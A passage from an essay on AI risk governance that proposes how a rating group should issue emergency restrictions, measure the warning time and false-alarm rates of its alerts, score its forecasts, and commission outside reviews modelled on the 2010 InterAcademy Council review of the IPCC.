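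The need for speed and some secrecy doesn't justify hiding the general test. Officials may have to act quickly because a 17-month review would be useless against a model that can attack hospitals today, and they may have to keep some details secret because a full public explanation might help attackers. Legislators could allow an emergency restriction that takes effect at once and expires after 30 days unless officials renew it with published reasons. Officials could withhold dangerous details until defenders had acted, as in coordinated disclosure. The rating group would state publicly whether the evidence met the test, and when it no longer did.

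### Judging the group's record

A group that rates others should record its own performance. One measure is warning time, the number of days between the group's alert and the day the authority would have learned of the danger anyway. Warning time is harder to measure than to define, as the warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks show.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the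 UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The June alert therefore gave defenders about three months' warning, though anyone assessing it in October would have called it a false alarm. It may also deserve only partial credit, because the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, not exploiting new ones. A group can avoid later arguments about whether an alert was right by stating in it what the group expects to happen, by when, and which figures would show that it was wrong.

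The share of alerts that authorities answer is simpler to measure. If a group issues ten alerts and officials act on three, decline five with published reasons and ignore two, they have answered 80 percent. The group shouldn't aim to have officials act on every alert, since the easiest way to achieve that is to warn them only about risks they already plan to address.

Some false alarms are worth having. If a response costs C, and an early response to a real danger saves L, an alert is worthwhile when the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

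p × L > C, or p > C / L.

For example, if it costs banks $1 million to tighten their checks on agents, and doing it in time would prevent $20 million in thefts, an alert is worth raising whenever the danger has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. At exactly 5 percent, 19 of every 20 alerts would be false alarms. The formula doesn't account for the risk that officials who have responded to 19 false alarms will ignore the twentieth alert. The group should therefore announce in advance how many false alarms it expects at each grade.

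Successful warnings can look like false alarms too. If banks tighten their checks and the predicted thefts don't happen, critics will say the danger was imaginary. The group can test this by asking the banks how many attempts the new checks blocked. If they blocked none, the critics may be right.

To check its past ratings, the group can score its members' forecasts with the Brier score and see whether the technologies it rated riskiest later caused the most harm per use. It should also record why each rating changed, so that it can tell how often it was wrong. Some ratings change because the world has changed, as when a bank sets up a new fraud team. Others change because the group misjudged something, as when models immediately beat a test that members expected to last a year.

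The group shouldn't evaluate all of this work itself. The best model for an outside review is the review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. After an outcry, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the council to examine the IPCC's procedures. A 12-member committee led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, published its findings in August 2010, about five months after the request.

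The committee examined how the IPCC chose authors, handled reviewers' comments, used sources that hadn't been peer reviewed and expressed uncertainty, but it didn't reassess climate science. It judged the process successful overall but found serious gaps. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, for instance, and the authors hadn't dealt with their comments properly. Some statements in the summary on climate impacts carried "high confidence" although there was little evidence for them. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy for its senior leaders and authors.

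In 2011 the IPCC adopted such a policy and a procedure for correcting errors, and it set up an executive committee that could act between plenary meetings. The reviewers had wanted the committee to include some people from outside the IPCC, but the IPCC filled it with its own office-holders and staff.

A group that rates AI should copy the limited scope, the outside reviewers and the speed, but shouldn't wait for a scandal. It could commission a review every two years from academies whose members had no part in its ratings. The reviewers would need both published and confidential files, including alerts the group considered but didn't send, because a list of sent alerts doesn't show which dangers the group missed. The group would then have six months to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why it had not.
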